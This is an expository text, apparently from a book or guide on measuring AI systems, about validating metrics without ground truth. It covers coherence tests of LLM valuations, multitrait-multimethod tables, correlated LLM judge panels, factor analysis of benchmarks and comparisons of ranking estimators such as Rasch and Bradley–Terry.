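Some questions have no agreed answer against which to check an edit or a score. Economists face this problem when they ask people how much they would pay for cleaner rivers, which have no market price. They cannot check whether an answer is right, but they can check whether answers change as economic theory predicts when the question changes. This is the network approach on a small scale, with well-established laws.

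Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published survey on water quality to six language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They told each model that it was advising a family of four with a stated income, and asked whether the family should vote for a policy that would improve water quality but add an annual tax for five years. The scenarios combined three kinds of improvement with three areas: the family's own watershed (the land that drains into its local river), a distant watershed of the same size, and a region about 25 times larger that included the family's home. They tested each scenario at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and three incomes, and asked every question ten times, which produced 16,200 votes. They treated the lowest tax at which fewer than half of a model's votes were "yes" as the maximum value it placed on the policy.

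Casting the models as advisers makes failures easier to interpret. If an adviser values a larger improvement below a smaller one, the advice is wrong, whereas a person who would pay less for the larger improvement may be tired or confused.

The first prediction was that support should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely, voting "yes" all 600 times in the first round of the study at an income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted "yes" 87 per cent of the time at that price. The two newest models behaved as theory predicts. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted "yes" and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the watershed was distant, but supported improving the family's own watershed at almost any price.

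The second prediction was that a policy should be worth at least as much as a smaller policy that it contains. Nearly all the models' answers satisfied this prediction when one policy cleaned the water more thoroughly than another, but fewer did when one policy covered a larger area. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued improvements to the whole region below the same improvements to the local watershed inside it. The two newest models passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score.

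Finally, a policy should be worth more to a richer family. The value did not fall with income in any of 69 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the values for the richest families were above the highest tax in the survey. A model that always votes "yes" can hardly fail a test of scope or income, so these tests are informative only for models whose votes depend on the size of the tax.

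A failure may also have a cause unrelated to economics. Alexander and Kling did not vary the order of the "yes" and "no" options, so a preference for one of them could explain why some models supported the policy at any price. They planned the first round as exploration but recorded their predictions for the later tests of income and area in advance, so those tests are better evidence than the early results.

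Passing all the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. The tests cannot detect an error that inflates every value by the same factor, however large. If a model's values satisfy every prediction and are all multiplied by ten, support will still fall as the tax rises, larger policies will still be worth at least as much as the smaller ones they contain, and richer families will still be willing to pay more.

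Results from the two newest models show that this matters in practice. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times those of the people who took the original survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. People's answers may be wrong too, but the two models' figures for the family cannot both be right. The tests also don't show how a model arrives at its values. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by always recommending a fixed share of the family's income, with a discount for distant rivers, without ever considering water quality.

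## Convergent and discriminant validity: do separate measures agree, and only where they should?

An evaluator can compare a score with other scores even when nobody knows the right answers. The company's helpfulness scores should agree with a survey that asks users how helpful each system was, which would be evidence of convergent validity. They should agree much less with ratings of politeness, which would be evidence of discriminant validity.

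Campbell and Fiske asked for convergent and discriminant evidence together. Either is easy to get alone. Random numbers, offered as a measure of helpfulness, would pass a discriminant check against politeness because they are unrelated to it. A word count will agree with any other metric that gives longer answers higher scores. In an AI example from Kearns, two mathematics benchmarks that rank models in the same order may both measure mathematical ability. But if a geography quiz also produces that order, the agreement is not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, since all three tests could be measuring something more general.

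### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske's table shows convergent and discriminant evidence at once. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that they wanted a procedure researchers could use, because the idea of a nomological network did not include one.

The table needs at least two traits and two methods. A trait is a property the researcher wants to measure, and a method is a way of measuring it, such as a questionnaire, a particular rater or an LLM judge. The researcher measures every trait with every method and correlates each measure with all the others. Four traits and three methods give 12 measures and 66 correlations.

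Xiao and colleagues made such a table from SummEval, in which three experts rated summaries by 17 systems for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They treated each expert as a method. The excerpt below covers two experts and three qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, consistency is whether the facts match the article, and relevance is whether the summary includes what matters. Diagonal values are alphas, and the rest are Kendall's τ.

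| | Coherence, expert 1 | Consistency, expert 1 | Relevance, expert 1 | Coherence, expert 3 | Consistency, expert 3 | Relevance, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | 0.96 | | | | | |
| Consistency, expert 1 | 0.35 | 0.98 | | | | |
| Relevance, expert 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.92 | | | |
| Coherence, expert 3 | **0.69** | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.95 | | |
| Consistency, expert 3 | 0.28 | **0.79** | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.98 | |
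| Relevance, expert 3 | 0.72 | 0.33 | **0.78** | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The diagonal holds each measure's reliability. The bold figures are the validity coefficients, which show how well the two experts agree about the same quality. The other six figures in the same block of nine compare one expert's rating of a quality with the other expert's rating of a different quality. The two small triangles next to the diagonal compare different qualities rated by the same expert.

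*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the table to ergonomic assessments, restates Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading it. The main ones are:

- The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the table.
- Each validity coefficient should be substantial.
- It should exceed the other figures in its row and column of the block, because two experts ought to agree more about coherence than one's coherence ratings agree with the other's relevance ratings.
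- It should also exceed the correlations between different qualities in a single expert's ratings.

Consistency passes easily, since the experts agree on it at 0.79 and it correlates with other qualities at no more than 0.39. Coherence fails because the experts agree on it at only 0.69, while expert 1's coherence ratings correlate at 0.72 with expert 3's relevance ratings and at 0.71 with expert 1's own relevance ratings. The margins for coherence are tiny, since 17 systems make 136 pairs and ranking two of those pairs differently changes τ by about 0.03. The reliability rule is too easy to pass here, because τ is usually lower than alpha for reasons unrelated to validity.

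The three experts' agreement on coherence ranges from 0.69 to 0.81, and each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlate at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic under two names.

In the rest of their table, coherence and relevance correlate almost as strongly between experts (0.65 on average) as within one expert's ratings (0.67). If each expert had let an overall impression of a system colour both ratings, the gap would be larger. So either all three experts understood the two terms in overlapping ways, or the systems that organise their summaries well also choose their content well. Xiao and colleagues recommend checking the definitions, the instructions to raters and whether the test set can separate the two qualities.

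Fluency has weaker discriminant validity. The experts' fluency ratings correlate with one another at 0.52 on average, but with relevance ratings at 0.56. Expert 1's fluency ratings correlate more strongly with every expert's relevance ratings (0.65 to 0.74) than with the other experts' fluency ratings (0.53 and 0.63). There is therefore little reason to think that a metric trained on these fluency ratings would measure fluency specifically.

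Benchmarks rarely fit this design, because nobody builds every combination of concept and format. Desai and colleagues adapted the table by assigning a concept to each of their 56 benchmarks and correlating the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks. They averaged the correlations separately for pairs that share a concept and pairs that don't, and checked whether benchmarks of different concepts agree more than expected when they share a method.

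### A coherence scorer that follows fluency

Xiao and colleagues also compared the experts' ratings with scores from G-Eval, which uses a separate prompt for each quality. The table shows how the GPT-4 version's scores correlate with the experts' combined ratings.

| GPT-4 scorer designed for | Experts' coherence | Experts' consistency | Experts' fluency | Experts' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
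| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The coherence scorer correlates with expert coherence ratings at 0.65, but it correlates more strongly with fluency and relevance, at 0.75 each. A study that tested only for convergence would miss this problem. The experts' own confusion of coherence with relevance might explain part of it, but can't explain the result for fluency, because the experts' combined coherence and fluency ratings correlate at only 0.46.

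The consistency scorer does much better, so the coherence scorer's failure does not generalize to all LLM judges. For measuring consistency, Xiao and colleagues prefer an older metric called SummaQA, which tests whether a program can answer questions about the article from the summary. It correlates with expert consistency ratings slightly less than the GPT-4 scorer does, but it hardly responds to the other three qualities. Their preference seems right for a developer checking whether a change has reduced factual errors, since smoother sentences are unlikely to raise the score. Someone who only wants to rank systems might still prefer the GPT-4 scorer for its higher correlation.

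### Shared-method variance

Two scores can agree because the same method produced them. A judge biased toward confident prose may give a confident summary high marks for both coherence and accuracy. Psychologists call this shared-method variance.

Suppose a judge's scores get 40 per cent of their variance from the trait being scored, 40 per cent from the judge's general habits and 20 per cent from noise. If two traits are unrelated, the judge's scores for them will still correlate at 0.40, entirely because of those habits. If a second judge has the same proportions but unrelated habits, the two judges' scores will correlate at 0.40 for the same trait and at zero for different traits.

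Now suppose the two judges' habits correlate at 0.50, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways. The judges' agreement about the same trait rises from 0.40 to 0.60, although neither measures it any better. Their agreement about different traits rises from zero to 0.20. A study that reported only the 0.60 would count the shared habits as validity. A researcher who had measured both traits would also see the 0.20 and have reason to suspect shared habits.

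This pattern is much stronger in Xiao and colleagues' data. Scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated at 0.59 on average when both models scored the same quality, and at 0.56 when each scored a different one. Some of the correlation between different qualities is genuine, since the qualities are related, but the two models' agreement is very weak evidence that either can tell the qualities apart.

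Methods can also overlap in less obvious ways. Contreras used a multitrait-multimethod table to compare the questionnaire for language models described earlier with a standard human personality inventory. The same model answers both, so a habit such as agreeing with every statement could affect both sets of scores. Comparing the questionnaire with ratings of the model's behaviour is a harder test. Contreras made human ratings the main criterion because LLM judges also work in text and may share biases with the models they rate. Two estimators run on the same data overlap even more, because any quirk in the data affects both.

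Researchers often treat the distance between two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, as a measure of a social concept. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found studies that used nearly identical distances to measure different concepts, some of them contradictory. Any two of these measures would converge almost perfectly, even though they are meant to measure different concepts.

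They use scientific novelty as an example. Even if an embedding kept a paper's ideas separate from its topic, style and other features, the squared distance between two papers would be

(difference in ideas)² + (difference in everything else)²

If the difference is 1 in ideas and 3 in everything else, nine-tenths of the squared distance comes from everything else. Li and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite the paper to remove its claims of novelty but keep its topic, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. This helps only if the rewriting changes nothing else, which the researcher would have to check.

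### How many independent judges are on a panel?

Evaluators often use several LLM judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. This works less well the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

Let a panel have k judges whose errors all have variance σ², and let ρ̄ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of their errors then has variance

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ̄]

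With independent judges ρ̄ is zero and the variance is σ²/k. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the real panel's:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ̄]

The effective number of judges in a panel of k is k if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if their errors are identical. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, so with an average correlation of 0.5 no panel could be equivalent to more than two independent judges.

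*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time.

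Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. "Wrong" here means only that a judge disagreed with most people. Ambiguous sentences don't seem to fully explain the errors, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, which reduced the average correlation to 0.06.

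Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. That correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and averaged 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

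Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were less correlated in a panel of weaker judges. The panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weights models with two styles of prompt each, and each judge chose the better of two responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right much more often, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

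The overlap matters when an evaluator tests whether one system is better than another. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and ran two significance tests on the ten judges' votes. The first test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and the second treated each pair of responses as a single observation. In one category of prompts, 28 per cent of the draws gave a significant result only on the first test. An evaluator using the first test would report many differences that the data do not support.

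A higher effective number does not guarantee a more accurate panel. Adding five open-weights judges to six leading ones raised the number from 1.88 to 3.83, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent. The average correlation can also fall while the majority becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues describe cases in which this happened because errors were concentrated in a group of judges with a common weakness.

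Automated judges with different designs may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. When one of them, Jev, was confidently wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have matched 50.3 per cent of the time. On all seven datasets with graded ratings, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with people. For essays by language learners, agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

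The judges' disagreement with the human raters could come from the rubrics rather than from a shared blind spot. The judges all read rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, while the human raters followed each dataset's original instructions. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and the LLM judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that rating conventions missing from the rubrics could produce this pattern, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be correct applications of a different standard.

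### Factor analysis and the general factor

A table of correlations becomes hard to read when it covers dozens of benchmarks. Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. With one factor F, each score is

X_j = λ_j × F + U_j

where λ_j is the loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on the factor, and U_j is everything specific to that score, including noise. If all variables have a variance of 1 and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. Suppose three benchmarks correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three figures, so a single factor is enough. It accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in the first benchmark's scores, 64 per cent in the second's and 49 per cent in the third's.

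In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which scores load on which factors and tests whether the model fits, whereas an exploratory analysis derives the loadings from the data. Xiao and colleagues specified four factors for the SummEval experts' scores, one for each quality. The model fitted very well, but the coherence and relevance factors correlated at 0.86, while the other correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68, so the good fit did not show that the experts had measured four clearly separate qualities.

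Factor analyses of AI benchmarks usually find that almost all the scores correlate with each other. Kearns describes two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They extracted three factors, and the largest, which they named "comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models in 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.73. They called the factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance "artificial general ability", by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests.

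The researcher chooses these names. The analysis shows only that one variable could account for much of the pattern. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher also partly chooses the factors, because different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations equally well. For example, one set may have a dominant general factor, while another may have several narrower factors that correlate.

### Model size as a common cause

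Two benchmarks could measure unrelated abilities and still rank models in much the same order, because larger models tend to do better at most tasks. Similarly, among children of mixed ages, those with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age.

Partial correlation estimates how strongly two scores, X and Y, would correlate if a third variable, Z, did not vary:

r(X, Y given Z) = [r(X, Y) − r(X, Z) × r(Y, Z)] / √[(1 − r(X, Z)²) × (1 − r(Y, Z)²)]

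Suppose the company's helpfulness scores correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size, and geography quiz scores correlate with it at 0.7. If helpfulness and geography have nothing else in common, their scores will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, but the partial correlation controlling for size will be zero. If the second measure were called "usefulness" instead of "geography", the company might mistake the 0.56 for convergent validity. If the observed correlation were 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.33, so something besides size would connect the two scores.

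Kearns tested this explanation on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then used each model's number of parameters to predict its score on every task, and correlated the parts of the scores that size had not predicted. The average fell to 0.48. Size thus accounted for some of the agreement, but most of it remained. (Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because developers can train a small model on far more data than a large one.)

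A standard factor analysis of the same tasks produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. Model size predicted 47 per cent of the variation in models' scores on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is mainly a stand-in for size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, together with measurement error, produce the task scores. In this analysis, two large factors replaced the dominant one and accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance.

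The results don't fully support Kearns's explanation. The new model also rescaled the task scores so that size could have an S-shaped effect on them. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the dominant factor still disappeared, and the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. The rescaling, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor. Also, more than half of the variation in the original factor was unrelated to parameter count.

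Kearns also tested whether the new capability estimates could predict performance on a task left out of the analysis, fitting the prediction to the lower-scoring four-fifths of models on that task and testing it on the top fifth. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that summarises the benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error, and 3.561 for model size alone. The new method did better than the existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks. This is promising, but the difference in average error is far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 per cent of it comes from a single task, which asks at what time of day a person could have done something. The test also doesn't isolate the benefit of including size, because the two methods treat measurement error differently too.

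A more basic objection to removing size from the correlations is that, if larger models have more of some real general ability, removing size also removes part of that ability. Suppose two metrics each correlate at 0.9 with the ability, and the ability correlates at 0.9 with the logarithm of size. If size affects the scores only through the ability, the metrics correlate at 0.81 with each other and with the logarithm of size. Their partial correlation is then only 0.45, although both measure the same ability very well. If the ability depended only on size, the partial correlation would be zero.

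Correlations alone can't show whether size improves one general ability or many separate ones. Kearns acknowledges that the study is observational and suggests experiments on the mechanisms inside models. A simpler experiment would be to train a model further on mathematics, without changing its size, and see which other scores rise. If only the mathematics scores rose, that would be evidence against a single ability behind all the benchmarks, but a general ability could still exist alongside narrower ones.

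Whether the company should control for size depends on what it wants to claim. If it only wants to know whether two metrics rank the 20 systems in the same order, it should use the ordinary correlation. To claim that its metric measures helpfulness rather than general capability, it should also compare systems of similar size and check whether the metric still agrees with the user survey.

### When two measures disagree

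Researchers test convergent validity far more often than discriminant validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, July 2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks among them. For 39 of the tasks, researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same concept (a chart in the review gives 38). For eight tasks they reported no validation, and when they did report some, they usually checked only one aspect of validity.

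The comparison measures were sometimes weak. Eight tasks used labels from an off-the-shelf program as the standard, and for six of them nobody had checked whether the program worked on that task. Desai, Card and Jacobs warn that relying on convergence alone can carry old mistakes into new measures. They suggest a discriminant check for a model that labels comments about neighbourhood safety, which is to give it complaints about the neighbourhood that do not mention safety. If the model labelled those as safety concerns, it would be measuring general dissatisfaction.

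Because of this emphasis on agreement, researchers are poorly prepared to interpret measures that disagree. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of questions about Hinduism. Some of the best models on the multiple-choice set ranked nearly last on the other set, where they had to choose how a passage continues. A low correlation between two such tests could mean that one is invalid, that the format affects scores more than the subject does, or that the tests cover different parts of the subject.

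When two measures agree less than expected, the evaluator should first check whether noise alone could explain the gap, since the measures' reliabilities limit how strongly their scores can correlate. If it can't, the next step is to compare the instructions and definitions behind the scores, because people and automated judges are likely to disagree if they follow different rubrics. Changing the format while keeping the questions the same can show whether the format is responsible.

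If the two measures still disagree, their correlations with other measures may give a reason to prefer one. Suppose the company's helpfulness metric disagrees with its user survey, and the metric correlates with answer length at 0.8 while the survey does at only 0.2. That is evidence against the metric, but it isn't decisive, because longer answers could really be more helpful and users might not notice. The company could pad some answers and see whether their scores on the metric rise.

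Averaging the two measures makes sense only if they measure the same thing and their errors differ. If users reward answers that are easy to follow and experts reward answers that are correct, an average could give the same score to a clear but wrong answer and a correct but confusing one. The company would do better to publish two rankings and say what each measures, so that a buyer screening medical advice could use the experts' ranking.

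## Comparing estimators of the same quantity

Two evaluators with the same answers from the same systems can rank the systems differently because they turn the answers into scores in different ways. An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of the estimand. The estimand is the quantity the evaluator wants to know, such as the share of all customers' questions that a system would answer correctly.

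Evaluators can easily change the estimand without noticing. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, describes two coding agents that solved 79.2 and 78.8 per cent of a benchmark's 500 tasks. These figures estimate success on the benchmark's mix of tasks. An evaluator who gives every software project equal weight, however many tasks it supplies, estimates a different quantity and could rank the agents in the opposite order without either calculation being wrong. As *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) explains, drawing a new sample from a population that the evaluator defined in advance changes only the estimate. But if the benchmark's tasks and weights define the population, changing the weights changes the estimand.

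### One set of answers, three scores

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, constructed a small example in which three systems answer eight questions.

| Questions | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |

The simplest estimator is the share of questions a system gets right, which is 6/8 for A, 5/8 for B and 2/8 for C.

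An item response model estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a system with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable.

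The Bradley–Terry model uses only comparisons between pairs. Each system has a strength π, and system i beats system j with probability

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth's *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley-Terry model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Chatbot leaderboards apply it to people's votes for the better of two answers. In the eight-question example, one system beats another on a question if only the first is right. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 6 to 2, and B beats C by 3 to 0.

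The table shows all three scores, with Bradley–Terry strengths given as logarithms. Only differences between abilities or between log strengths matter, so both columns are centred on zero. For the same reason, as *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) points out, Bradley–Terry scores from separate sets of comparisons are not comparable.

| System | Share right | Rasch ability | Bradley–Terry log strength |
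|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| B | 62.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| C | 25% | −1.48 | −1.01 |

Bradley–Terry ranks B narrowly first, although A answered more questions correctly and beat B head to head, because A lost to C twice and B never did. Without C, A would come first, so the order of A and B, unlike their shares of correct answers, depends on which other systems the evaluator includes.

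More data of the same kind would not remove the disagreement, because the two estimators have different estimands. The share of correct answers estimates the chance of answering a random question correctly, while Bradley–Terry estimates the strengths that best explain which system wins when exactly one of two is right. Repeating the eight questions a thousand times would multiply every count of wins by a thousand and leave the strengths unchanged.

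### When the rankings must match

If every system answers every question, the Rasch model must rank systems by the number they get right, because its ability estimates depend only on these totals. A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each question a weight a:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Questions that separate strong systems from weak ones get larger weights. A system can then outrank another that has more right answers, if it gets the heavily weighted questions right.

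If the evaluator counts a tie as half a win for each system, Bradley–Terry also ranks systems in the same order as their share of right answers on a complete set of answers, because every pair has the same number of comparisons. In the example, A would have 10.5 wins, B 9 and C 4.5. If the evaluator discards ties, the pairs have five, eight and three comparisons, and the two rankings may differ.

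Even without ties, all three rankings must match in the long run if the Rasch model is true. Under that model, the odds that system i answers a question correctly are e^(θ_i − b). When exactly one of two systems is right, the odds that it is i and not j are

e^(θ_i − b) / e^(θ_j − b) = e^(θ_i − θ_j)

The difficulty cancels, leaving the Bradley–Terry formula with π = e^θ. If the two rankings still differ on a large, complete set of answers, the Rasch model probably fits those answers poorly.

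On real benchmarks, the differences between estimators are usually small. Hariri and colleagues gave 20 models 80 attempts at each question from four mathematics competitions, and ranked the models with 72 methods. On each competition, the other methods' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by accuracy, and between 19 and 34 of them matched it exactly. The standard Rasch method and a version of Bradley–Terry that allows for ties matched the accuracy ranking on all four competitions, while Bradley–Terry without ties matched it on only one.

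Estimators can differ more when the data have more structure. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry and an item response model to the same safety tests of 61 model configurations, and the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Only the item response model could separate the difficulty of a prompt from the difficulty of a language.

Missing data can be a good reason not to use a simple average. If systems answered different questions, one may have a low average only because its questions were harder. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were much more robust than simpler methods when many comparisons were missing.

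### Three meanings of "consistent"

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it approaches the estimand as the data grow, and unbiased if it is right on average at a given sample size. Suppose an evaluator estimates a system's accuracy as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of right answers out of n. Eight out of ten gives 0.75, and 800 out of 1,000 gives 0.799. The rule is biased towards one half but consistent, because the bias disappears as n grows. *Standardized Descriptive Index for Measuring Deviation and Uncertainty in Psychometric Indicators* (2025) confuses the two. It correctly defines bias as the average estimate minus the estimand, but describes a biased estimator as one that fails to converge.

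Psychologists use "internal consistency" for how closely the items in a test are related, which coefficient alpha measures. People also call two estimators consistent if they give similar results. Comparing estimators checks only the second kind of consistency, and two estimators can agree closely while both are wrong.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares three estimators of the average difference between the scores that people would give two machine translation systems. One averages the differences on a few hundred human-rated texts, which is unbiased but noisy. Another averages an automated metric's differences over many thousands of texts. This is much less noisy, but if the metric is biased towards one system, the estimate converges to the wrong value. Estimates from two metrics with the same bias would agree more closely as the number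 of texts grew.

The third estimator uses the human ratings to correct the metric:

combined estimate = λ × (average metric difference on unrated texts) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on rated texts

Suppose λ is 1 and the metric puts the new system 5 points ahead on the unrated texts. On the rated texts, the metric puts it 6 points ahead and people put it 2 points ahead. The combined estimate is 5 + (2 − 6) = 1 point, which is lower than the human-only estimate of 2 because the metric's results suggest that the rated texts happened to suit the new system.

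For any fixed λ, the combined estimate is unbiased even if the metric is biased. With the best λ and many unrated texts, it needs fewer human ratings to reach the same precision. The share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation, across individual texts, between the metric's differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36 per cent of the ratings.

A method can also converge quickly on a ranking that differs from the one an evaluator wants. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four competitions, the rankings that Nanson's rule, a voting method, produced from a single attempt had an average τ of 0.89 with its ranking from all 80 attempts, the highest of any method. These single-attempt rankings had an average τ of only 0.81 with the ranking by accuracy.

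### Why correlation is not agreement

Suppose one estimator gives four systems scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and another gives them 20, 35, 50 and 65. The two sets of scores have a Pearson correlation of 1 but differ by 20, 15, 10 and 5 points. A company with a minimum score of 55 would approve two systems using the first estimator but only one using the second.

The mean difference is 12.5 points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6.5. The limits of agreement are

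mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

or about −0.2 to 25.2. If the differences are roughly normal, about 95 per cent of them should fall within these limits. Four systems are too few for a precise range. It also hides a pattern, because the gap shrinks as the scores rise. Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores would reveal it.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems:

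ICC = V_systems / (V_systems + V_estimators + V_residual)

V_estimators is the variance due to one estimator giving higher scores overall, and V_residual is the remaining variance. Here the ICC is 250/(250 + 72.9 + 20.8), or 0.73. If only the ranking matters, an evaluator can leave out V_estimators, which raises the ICC to 0.92. Like reliability, the ICC depends on how much the systems vary, so the same disagreements would give a higher ICC in a more varied group.

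The limits of agreement and the ICC make sense only when both estimators use the same units. Subtracting a Bradley–Terry strength from a percentage would be meaningless, but Kendall's τ can still compare how the two estimators rank the systems. τ is 1 for the four systems above. In the eight-question example, τ between Bradley–Terry and the share of correct answers is 0.33, because the two estimators agree on the order of two pairs of systems and disagree on one.

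An evaluator may also want to know which of two estimators agrees better with an outside measure. A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference:

1. Draw systems at random from the original list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original. Keep each system's three scores together.
2. Compute each estimator's correlation with the outside measure, and subtract one from the other.
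3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

Keeping the scores together matters because a system that one estimator happens to score accurately is often scored accurately by the other too. Suppose each correlation has a standard error of 0.20 and their errors correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.13, but an evaluator who treated the correlations as independent would calculate 0.28 and could miss a real difference.

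### From the same votes to different people

The strength of agreement between measures as evidence of validity depends on what the measures share. In the water-quality study (October 2026), language models advised a family on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Alexander and Kling compared the resulting valuations with another calculation from the same votes, with answers to a differently worded question, and with people's valuations.

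Besides their main estimator, the lowest tax at which "yes" votes fell below half, they fitted a smooth curve to the votes:

P(yes at tax t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − βt))

The estimated value of the policy is α/β, the tax at which the curve crosses one half. Some small differences between the two estimators' results were inevitable, because the main estimator could return only the ten tax levels in the survey, while the curve could return any amount.

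The two estimators mostly led to the same conclusions. With the curve, no model significantly violated the predictions about cleaner water, distance or income. The estimators differed more on area. With the main estimator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often valued the whole region less than the local watershed inside it. With the curve, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures was statistically significant ($919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed), but none of GPT-4o's were. Alexander and Kling call this comparison a weak test of convergent validity because both estimators use the same votes. If a model tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question, both estimates would be too high.

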